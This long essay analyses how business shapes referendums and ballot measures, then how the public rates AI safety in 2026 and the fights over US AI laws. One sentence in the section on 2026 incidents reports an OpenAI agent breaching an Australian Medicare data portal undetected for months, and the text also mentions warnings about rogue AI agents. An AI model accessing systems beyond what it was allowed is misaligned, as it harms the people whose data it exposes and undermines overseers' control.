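In June 2015, two years after approving the initiative against "rip-offs", Swiss voters voted on a proposed 20% national tax on estates above 2 million francs. The small Evangelical People's Party, the Social Democrats, the Greens and the unions supported it. Two-thirds of the money would go to the public pension fund and the rest to the cantons, which would lose their own power to tax inheritances.

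The business federations had fought the pay initiative by warning that large companies would leave. This time they talked mainly about family firms, whose heirs might have to sell the firm or borrow to pay the tax. The initiative promised relief for such firms but left the amounts to parliament, so its supporters could not say exactly how much heirs would owe. Opponents also attacked a clause that counted gifts made since January 2012.

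Polls showed opposition growing as the vote approached, and 71% voted no, with a majority against in every canton. Nobody knows exactly what each side spent, because Swiss law did not yet require campaigns to disclose their spending. Patrick Emmenegger and Paul Marx, who studied the vote in 2019, attribute much of the result to warnings about jobs and family businesses. Morgan and Ibsen add that Swiss managers had become more united as their companies expanded abroad, and that this expansion made their threats to move investment more credible.

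The result is weaker evidence of business power than its size suggests. Swiss voters reject about nine in ten popular initiatives, and most cantons had already stopped taxing what children inherit, so many people would probably have opposed the tax without any campaign. A tougher proposal did worse in November 2025, when 78% voted against taxing inheritances above 50 million francs at 50%. Peter Spuhler, the main shareholder of the train maker Stadler Rail, had said that he would have to leave the country to avoid the tax.

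Companies can also use their economic importance to influence votes that aren't about tax. In *Business Power in Noisy Politics*, Rinscheid combined an analysis of the public debate before a Swiss vote on energy policy with survey data on how people voted. The results suggest established energy companies used their structural power to shape voters' choices. In a referendum, voters have to consider the risk of losing investment, which is usually a concern for ministers.

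### Campaigns and warnings that failed

Massachusetts voters have twice sided with independent garages against carmakers. In 2012, about 86% backed a measure that required manufacturers to share repair information. The carmakers had already agreed to a compromise in the legislature and hardly campaigned. In 2020, they spent about $26 million fighting a second measure, which covered data that cars transmit wirelessly. One of their advertisements suggested that a stalker could use the data to follow a woman to her car. Three-quarters of voters still backed the measure.

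The carmakers were up against another industry, as chains that sell car parts and repair cars spent about $25 million in favour of the measure. Drivers also had an obvious interest in cheaper repairs. The carmakers did gain time by suing. The state didn't begin enforcing the measure until June 2023, and a federal judge rejected the lawsuit in February 2025.

In 2016, before their similar campaign in California, Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a ballot measure in Austin, Texas. The city council wanted drivers to give fingerprints for background checks, and the measure would have replaced that rule with a lighter one. Opponents of the measure had a tiny fraction of the companies' money. The companies threatened to leave if they lost, and they did so two days after 56% of voters rejected the measure. In 2017 the Texas legislature took the power to regulate ride-hailing away from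 cities and dropped the fingerprint requirement, and the companies returned.

#### Uber in New York

In July 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing fleets while the city studied traffic. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app, which showed customers a map with no cars or a 25-minute wait and invited them to write to the mayor and the council, as thousands did. Uber also ran television advertisements saying that the limit would hurt drivers and neighbourhoods outside Manhattan that taxis ignored. The city dropped the plan within a week after the option appeared.

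Uber tried much the same tactics in August 2018, but the council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing most new licences for a year. It also told the city's taxi regulator to set minimum pay for drivers. The number of cars for hire had grown from about 63,000 in 2015 to more than 100,000, and several drivers in financial trouble had killed themselves in 2018. Uber had also had a year of scandals about how it treated its own staff. The city later kept the cap, and most ride-hailing drivers still can't easily get a new licence.

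Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen explain both results in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020). They describe a "platform power" that comes from consumers who rely on a service and will resent any politician who takes it away. A company with millions of such users can reach them directly, without persuading a newspaper. But Culpepper and Thelen think this support is fragile, because people can start to think as citizens rather than customers. In 2015 New Yorkers heard mostly about waiting times, while in 2018 they also heard about drivers' debts and deaths. Traffic and drivers' pay had also got worse, however, so the council might have acted even if customers' views hadn't changed.

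#### Britain and Europe

Britain has voted twice on its membership of the European institutions, and business wanted to stay in both times. In 1975 the campaign to stay had more than ten times as much money as its opponents and won 67% of the vote. In 2016, the campaigners for staying reported spending £19.3 million to their opponents' £13.3 million, and 52% voted to leave. Feldmann and Morgan (2021), in *Brexit and British Business Elites*, compare the two votes and trace the difference to three conditions:

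- **Incentive.** Companies will pay the cost of a public campaign if they see an urgent threat. In the 1970s they feared a strong labour movement and a left that was close to controlling the state.
- **Legitimacy.** Voters must think that business is speaking for the whole economy. If they see a narrow interest, the campaign can backfire and damage the standing of business on other issues too.
- **Cohesion.** Companies must be able to act together.

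British companies were much less united in the 2016 referendum on EU membership. Morgan and Ibsen explain that the pursuit of shareholder value had led each firm to put its own interests first. Some hedge fund managers wanted to escape European regulation, while many firms that preferred to stay kept quiet for fear of offending customers or politicians. Tim Martin, the owner of the Wetherspoon pub chain, became a well-known business voice for leaving. Business was still weakened after the vote, and its associations could not secure the close trading relationship they wanted. Britain left the EU's single market at the end of 2020.

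The two votes were forty years apart and differed in far more than how companies behaved. In 2016 many voters cared a great deal about immigration and sovereignty, and warnings about exports addressed neither. The sides were less than four percentage points apart, so a united business campaign might have changed the result, but no one can show that it would have.

### California's ballot in November 2026

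Campaigns spent nearly $1 billion on the 14 measures on California's 2026 ballot, a record according to *What we know about results in all 14 California ballot propositions* (Echelman, 2026). The most expensive fight was over Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. A health workers' union proposed it to replace federal health care money the state was losing.

The Santa Clara's *California Voters Reject Prop. 40 Billionaire Tax* (2026) reports that wealthy opponents gave $378.4 million to defeat the tax, while its supporters raised $33.5 million. Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave $102 million and moved out of the state. Opponents said the tax had already driven billionaires away and would reduce the income tax revenue that pays for public services. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, and the state's largest teachers' union made a similar argument, although the Democratic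 Party supported the measure. The tax lost 52.8% to 47.2%.

| Measure | Earlier poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 22 (2020) | September: 39% yes, about 36% no | 58.6% yes, 41.4% no |
| Proposition 40 (2026) | August: 48% yes, 41% no | 47.2% yes, 52.8% no |

The August figures come from a Berkeley poll reported in NBC Palm Springs' *California Voters Divided on Propositions 39 and 40, New Poll Finds* (2026). The same institute found 52% in favour in March, according to KALW's *New Berkeley, IGS poll out on billionaires wealth tax and voter ID* (2026). The share in favour hardly changed between August and November, and nearly all the growth was in the no vote. In both contests, the campaign with more than ten times as much money gained most of the late support, but it was also defending the status quo, so the polls can't show whether money or a preference for the status quo explains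 the gain.

Billionaires also funded their own measure, Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on personal property. The Associated Press reported that it would pass when it was ahead by 2.6 points with about 96% of votes counted. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) describes it as a new obstacle to future wealth taxes. The opponents of Proposition 40 thus ended up better protected than before the union challenged them.

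Two results on the same day went the other way. The California Chamber of Commerce sponsored Proposition 45, which would have limited environmental reviews of housing, public transport and some other projects to 365 business days and given courts 270 days to settle lawsuits over them. Supporters spent $41 million and promised lower building costs, while environmental groups, unions and others spent $30 million against it. With 76% of the votes counted, it was losing by 55.7% to 44.3% (Reyes-Velarde, 2026, *Californians vote to keep environmental protections, even with the red tape*). Nearly 59% voted for Proposition 3, which makes permanent an income tax on people earning more than about $360,000. The tax had existed since 2012, so voters had already seen how the state fared with it.

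Proposition 40 is an imperfect test of business power because it would have taxed about 200 people, not companies, and some of the donors were defending their own fortunes. But they used the same arguments companies use, including the warning about lost investment, on voters who had wanted the tax in March.

### What campaign money can do

Famous contests can mislead because people remember the most expensive ones. In *The Populist Paradox* (1999), Elisabeth Gerber examined 168 ballot measures in eight American states. Economic groups, such as companies and trade associations, were good at blocking proposals they disliked but had trouble passing their own. Citizen groups, which have members and volunteers but less money, passed theirs more often. Gerber concluded that rich interests cannot simply buy laws through direct democracy.

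Most California ballot initiatives fail. Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, counts 410 that reached the ballot between 1911 and the 2026 election, of which 141 became law. Any group that wants a no vote therefore starts with an advantage.

Later researchers doubted that money works only for the no side. Thomas Stratmann (2006) compared television advertising on the same measures in different parts of California, so that the content of the measure could not explain the difference. He found that advertising for a measure was about as effective as advertising against it. John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser (2011) argued that earlier studies had missed this because supporters spend most when they expect to lose, so heavy spending in favour often accompanies defeat even if it wins votes. Using statistical methods that account for this, they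 found that spending on each side had a strong effect on California measures from 1976 to 2004. Early polls on some of the measures supported this finding.

The best evidence comes from a 2008 experiment in Oregon. Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton worked with a progressive political group that mailed voting advice to households in randomly chosen precincts. The mail shifted votes both for and against measures, and the results suggest that two initiatives would have passed if the group had not campaigned against them. Companies and other groups can both use this method, but companies can usually afford more of it.

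These studies contradict Gerber less than they seem to, because spending can help a business measure and still leave it short of a majority, as the Chamber of Commerce found in 2026. The studies are harder to reconcile with Culpepper, who expected managers' advantage to come mainly from expertise and contacts that become less useful when the public is paying attention. Money remains useful under public attention and may even become more useful.

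### When business wins in public

| Contest | Was business united? | Was it defending existing practice? | Result for business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian mining tax, 2010 | Largely | Yes | Won |
| Swiss inheritance tax, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Won |
| New York ride-hailing cap, 2015 | No, taxi owners wanted the cap | Yes | Won |
| Austin fingerprint rule, 2016 | Ride-hailing firms mostly | Partly | Lost, then won in the legislature |
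| British EU membership, 2016 | No | Yes | Lost |
| New York ride-hailing cap, 2018 | No, taxi owners wanted the cap | Yes | Lost |
| California drivers, 2020 | App companies, yes | Yes, though the law had changed | Won |
| Massachusetts car data, 2020 | No | Yes | Lost |
| California environmental reviews, 2026 | Largely | No | Lost |

None of these conditions guarantees victory. Having a status quo to defend helped in California in 2020 but did not save Uber in New York in 2018, and Uber had won in New York in 2015 despite opposition from the taxi industry. Unity seems to matter most because a rival company can pay for the other side's advertisements and supply experts who contradict the warnings.

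A company's warnings work when voters can picture the harm and believe the company might cause it. A driver with fewer shifts or a bakery that closes is easier to picture than a fall in national income. Uber's threat to leave Austin was sincere, but voters still rejected its measure, perhaps because they resented the pressure or thought they could manage without Uber.

Customers are valuable allies for a business, but their support doesn't fully explain why Proposition 22 passed. Support was highest in rural counties far from the apps' main markets, while San Francisco, where Uber has its headquarters, voted 60% against. If reliance on the service had decided the result, support should have been higher where more people used the apps. The campaign may have gained more from using the apps to recruit drivers as spokespeople than from customers' fear of losing a ride.

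The successful campaigns all presented a company's interest as someone else's. Bell (2025), in *The public interest requirement in quiet business politics and noisy business politics*, drew on interviews with senior government relations executives at large Australian firms and concluded that business has to do this. When voters are paying attention, they can decide whether a company wins. Bell argues that the requirement also applies in private lobbying, because ministers want policies that will look good to voters later. This challenges the idea that managers get whatever they want when the public isn't paying attention. But executives may prefer to describe their work as a search for the public interest, and an argument that sounds public-spirited can still lead to a rule that mainly benefits the firm.

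Even a company that can win in public may prefer to settle. Uber proposed a 2026 ballot measure that would, among other things, have capped lawyers' fees in car crash cases at 25%, as Mass Transit reported. Injury lawyers responded with a measure to make ride-hailing companies more liable for drivers' misconduct. By April the lawyers had raised $65 million and Uber $35 million, according to IVN's *Billionaires, Voter ID, Uber, and More*. On 18 June the two sides made a deal that took both measures off the ballot. Uber promised new safety measures, and the lawyers accepted limits on some claims for medical expenses.

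## How much attention the public pays to AI safety

Culpepper's thesis should also apply to frontier AI firms, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their influence depends on how AI ranks against voters' other concerns. In 2026 it ranked low, even though most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them. The partial exception was data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI models run on.

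### How worried people are

The pollster AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

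Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same month, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned about a more extreme danger, that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked what AI companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% said they should slow down. Most (86%) supported independent safety standards, even if the standards delayed development.

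The wording of a question changes the size of these majorities but not their direction. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random and found that more people were negative than positive in all five. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer that Pew offered. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said harm and 34% said good.

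Public concern about AI has not kept pace with the technology. In Pew Research Center's yearly figures (2026), the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and was still 52% in 2026. Semafor reports a recent rise in another survey, by Bentley University and Gallup, in which nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

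Liberals and conservatives have also moved apart. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A party divide would make AI an easier issue for voters to judge, but it would also split the public, which helps companies.

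Quinnipiac also found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This distrust has limited bearing on quiet politics, because the deference Culpepper describes comes from legislators, officials and reporters, who may rely on a company's engineers even when voters distrust its chief executive.

### How AI ranks against other issues

Few people bring up AI unprompted. When Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem, the category closest to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". In each of the seven polls up to July 2026, 1% or less of respondents gave an answer in that category, although they could name more than one problem (Gallup, 2026). The category probably misses some concern about AI, because somebody who fears losing a job to it might have answered "unemployment".

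Concern about AI can be widespread even when its salience is low. In September 2026, 73% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In an October NBC News poll, 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, as Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes.

Most of those three voters were probably not thinking about human survival either. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, describes a survey of 1,952 registered voters by the polling firm TrueDot.ai in late October. The harms of AI were the main worry about data centres for 15% of them. If the same proportion held among the three in 100 who put data centres first, the calculation would be

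3% × 0.15 = 0.45%

or about one voter in 220. This is only a rough guide, because people who put data centres first may have different worries from other voters. A list that includes data centres but not AI safety also gives someone who fears uncontrolled AI no obvious answer. Gallup's open question avoids that problem, but its July results came before the warnings about AI agents that preceded Quinnipiac's September poll.

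Wlezien's model of weights and gaps helps explain the difference, since it implies that a person can think AI is going badly and still give it little weight beside the price of food. In October, Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that Americans in Chapman University's survey of fears were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of not having enough money for the future. Yet two weeks later the cost of living was near the top of voters' concerns, far ahead of AI.

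#### What voters said around the midterm elections

Surveys around the congressional elections of 3 November gave answers that ranged from 1% to 57%:

| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, half the sample | How much did candidates' positions on data centres influence your vote? | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
| NBC exit poll | How much did AI and data centres matter to your vote for Congress? | 56% a crucial or major factor |
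| TrueDot, other half | Did these positions influence your vote at all? If so, how much? | 33% said they did |
| AP Voter Poll | How important were AI data centres to your vote? | About 25% crucial |
| NBC poll, October | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% AI data centres |
| TrueDot, all respondents | What is the most important issue in your vote? | 3% data centres |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote? | 1% AI |

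TrueDot randomly assigned people to the two halves of its sample, so apart from chance, the 24-point difference between them comes from the wording. Many people will say an issue mattered at least somewhat if a pollster asks how much it mattered, but fewer will if they can first say that it didn't matter.

OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and might have welcomed a finding that few voters cared, but NBC's October poll also found 3%. Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Culpepper's term for this is latent opinion.

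The rankings fit Culpepper's definition of salience better than the larger figures do, because they compare issues. Even the 56% in NBC's exit poll was lower than the figures for government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%). About four in ten voters told the Associated Press that the economy was the country's most important issue, and about three in ten said the state of democracy (PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026)).

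In reply, Reason makes the fair point that hardly anyone would have named data centres as the top issue in 2024, so even 3% is a sharp rise. A politician in a close race may also worry about an issue that ranks fifth, particularly when 23% of voters call it crucial.

### Which parts of AI people notice

Data centres are the only part of AI that clearly became salient in 2026, especially where companies planned to build them. In May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48% of Americans were strongly opposed (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. In November, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on them.

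It is less clear that this is attention to AI. In TrueDot's survey, higher electricity bills were the most common worry about data centres, at 23%, ahead of AI's harms and strain on the grid at 15% each and water use at 13%. When University of Massachusetts researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Lundry concludes that voters were angry about the cost of living and that a data centre was something they could vote against. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, whom Mills quotes, thinks wider anxieties about AI also affected how people saw data centres. Both explanations can be true, but a company could answer complaints about bills by paying for its own power, without accepting any rule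 on the safety of its models.

Semafor reports that nearly eight in ten adults expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade. Fewer people feel personally threatened. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers fear technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Jobs could become salient faster than other AI risks because voters already care about the economy, and they would understand a wave of layoffs that employers blamed on AI without a technical explanation.

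There is less evidence on children and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Parents have sued chatbot makers over teenagers' suicides, so the risk to children has identifiable victims, as the Facebook scandal did. But "children's needs" of every kind got 1% or less in Gallup's polls. Deepfakes are one way people can use AI to do harm. Quinnipiac found 52% more concerned about such misuse and 33% more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

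Concern about the safety of frontier models is therefore very broad, but there is very little sign that the issue is salient. Voters say they want independent standards, but hardly any bring up the subject unprompted. This is the part of AI policy where Culpepper would expect companies to keep most of their influence.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed this

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government learned of it only in September. On 21 October the makers of PHP, a programming language that most websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. Several large organisations briefly limited access to their sites.

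American opinion did not clearly change after either event. In Quinnipiac's September survey, which followed public warnings about rogue AI agents, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. But people could have become more afraid of agents without changing their answer to a question about daily life. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests that opinion was less settled that same month, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious.

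Even a clear rise in September would be hard to attribute to the Medicare breach, because leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown at the time and President Trump was arguing against one. The companies' warnings fit poorly with the quiet politics account, in which managers do best by keeping a subject out of the news. Persily thinks such warnings, including those about job losses, made the public more anxious.

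The PHP flaws became public less than two weeks before the election, when voters mostly named prices, corruption and the war as the leading issues. That suggests the flaws did not make AI security a leading issue, but it doesn't show whether attention rose for a few days and then fell. Weekly counts of news articles or internet searches, like Rossi's newspaper counts after the Snowden leaks, would be needed to tell how long either incident held the public's attention.

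### Europe and Asia

Concern about AI varies by country. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* also places Americans among the more pessimistic. A Pew survey from spring 2025 found that half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16% in South Korea.

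These are measures of concern, and there is much less evidence on salience. In 2025, Gallup asked people in 107 countries to name their country's most important problem. The economy came first worldwide and politics in the United States, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Those headline results don't show how often Europeans or Asians named AI, so AI's low ranking in the United States may not hold elsewhere.

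### What the surveys cannot show about votes

The two versions of TrueDot's question suggest that people are poor judges of why they voted the way they did. Someone who had already decided to vote against the Republicans could later name data centres as a reason. Interviews with the same people before and after a candidate took a position would be stronger evidence.

We also can't infer from voters' opposition to data centres which way their votes moved. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats. But 62% of Republican voters also opposed one, according to figures Lundry cites, and they still voted mainly for Republicans. The University of Massachusetts researchers argue that the Republican Party's ties to the AI industry may have hurt it. This is plausible, but the survey can't separate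 that effect from Trump's unpopularity on other subjects.

Some of the opinions may also be weakly held. Eileen Yam, who studies public attitudes to science at Pew, told 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds. When her surveys offer "not sure" as an answer, up to about a fifth of respondents choose it on some questions. A poll without that option will record some views that people formed on the spot, and an advertising campaign could probably change those views most easily.

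Voters who care about AI safety also need a party to reward for acting on it. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Voters in that last group may care a great deal about AI safety but have no way to express it by choosing between the two parties.

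## AI laws from 2024 to 2026 as test cases

Since AI had low salience, Culpepper would expect frontier AI firms to have won most of the fights over AI law. They won several, but in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a clause that most of them wanted. The attention of reporters, governors and campaign groups varied from one fight to the next, while voters' priorities hardly changed, so the fights can be compared to some extent.

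### California's two attempts

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued a developer whose model helped cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

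OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate AI, not individual states. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told senators in 2023 that regulation was essential. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that he was lobbying against safety rules fifteen months later. Anthropic asked for amendments and got several, including the removal of a proposed state agency. It then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, adding "we are not certain of this". Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, supported the bill.

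The actors' union and more than 100 actors, directors and musicians urged Newsom to sign the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress warned him about its effect on California's "innovation economy". Voters had no settled view. Several polls found majorities in favour, but a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which told people that small startups could face large fines, found more people opposed than in favour.

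Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He could have reached that view without any lobbying. But he also noted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which suggests that structural power played a part too.

Newsom then sought advice from a group of experts that included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Their report recommended more transparency, and Wiener used it to write SB 53. The law requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. Wiener dropped a plan for outside audits before the final vote.

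Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Meta called it a step in the right direction. OpenAI argued against the bill and asked Newsom to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements instead. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto of SB 1047.

California passed SB 53, an AI safety law that got much less publicity than SB 1047. That contradicts the simplest version of the quiet politics thesis, but SB 53 also required much less. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that safety advocates, including his company, had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws because nothing more seemed possible.

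### New York changes its bill after the vote

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. As passed, it banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Trade groups that represent Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed it. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who leads its policy work, also criticised it.

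A New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill after both houses have passed it, and Kathy Hochul did so over the next six months. In December more than 150 parents asked her to sign the original text, but she signed on condition that the legislature weaken it. The final version dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and took much of its wording from California's law. The bill's sponsors did keep some stricter provisions, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

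As with the Volcker Rule, companies gained most after the public vote, while officials were settling the details. But Hochul had another reason to copy California, since companies can comply more cheaply with two similar laws than with two different ones. The parents' letter came late and concerned a bill about catastrophic risks, whereas most parents' groups were campaigning about chatbots and children.

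### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025, House Republicans put a clause in a budget bill of about a thousand pages. The clause would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. It was an extreme form of preemption (a federal rule overriding state laws) because it put no federal safety rules in their place. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pushed for the clause, and OpenAI also favoured preemption. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the clause in the *New York Times*.

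The House passed the budget bill by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, later said she had not known about the AI clause and would have voted no.

As news of the clause spread, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected. So did child-safety groups and musicians in Tennessee, where a 2024 law protects singers against AI copies of their voices. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee briefly agreed to a five-year compromise with Ted Cruz, the clause's main supporter in the Senate, that would have exempted some laws on children and artists. She then withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

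The vote margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once he was going to lose. Still, this is the best evidence for Culpepper's argument among the AI cases. The clause passed one house when few people knew about it and failed in the other less than six weeks later, with no change in what was known about AI. But the people who joined the fight were largely state officials defending their own powers, and they would have had reason to object even if no voter had heard of the clause.

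House leaders revived preemption in December 2025, when they tried to add it to the annual defence bill, but they gave up after members of both parties objected. Days later President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies got less than they would have from Congress. The order also called for a federal law that would leave state child-safety rules in place.

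### The federal bills of 2026

By June 2026, three states (California, New York and Illinois) had laws on frontier models. That month Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would, for three years, override state laws on developing AI models but not laws on how people use them. Trahan's office said the three frontier laws would be "federalized", but the draft does not distinguish this from preemption.

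In return, large developers would have faced some duties stricter than California's. They would have had to pass audits twice a year and could have been fined up to $1 million a day. Safety groups still objected. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into "a federal ceiling". His group had already begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed the draft, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

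In July Obernolte introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It had five original cosponsors, including Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its requirements increase with the developer's size. By mid-September committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

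That same week, the Associated Press reported that the House had passed a bill on the cost of powering data centres. As Culpepper would expect, the House had acted on the part of AI that voters had noticed, but the bill would only make state regulators consider whether utilities should charge data centres the full cost of new power.

### The bill Anthropic drafted

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess frontier developers. The developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it.

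The Commerce Department could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act and finds it weaker in several ways:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or common standards. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
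- To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluator's. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause, but the draft did not mention the harm from leaving it available.
- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.
- The department could never set standards of its own, so any tougher rule would need another act of Congress.

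Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape their developers' control, and AI that automates AI research.

Anthropic had said it opposed preemption unless Congress passed rigorous federal rules, so critics saw the draft as a retreat. Within days Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic had shared the text with only a few congressional offices, at their request, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He also said that some of Amodei's newer proposals were not yet ready to become legislation.

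This resembles Culpepper's account of quiet issues. A company with technical knowledge privately gave lawmakers a text, and it had to make concessions only after the text became public. But publicity didn't change the company's incentives, and nobody yet knows how far the revised bill will advance.

*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that the threshold of 50 people also drew criticism. California's law already used a similar threshold, so the criticism may show that people were paying more attention in 2026. But critics also had more to object to, because Anthropic's draft used the threshold to limit when the government could act, while California uses it to decide which risks a company must plan for.

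### An accord, then a request for limits

On 12 September Amodei called for companies and governments to slow the development of frontier AI. Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. Three days later, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump and Congress were not rushing to act. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that Sacks, Trump's adviser, called the alarm a political ploy by the biggest companies. He also suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had helped set off the alarm, was "orchestrated".

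The White House responded with a voluntary agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes four layers of controls, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start". The same day, Trump promised to support the rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and said he planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Reuters later reported that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

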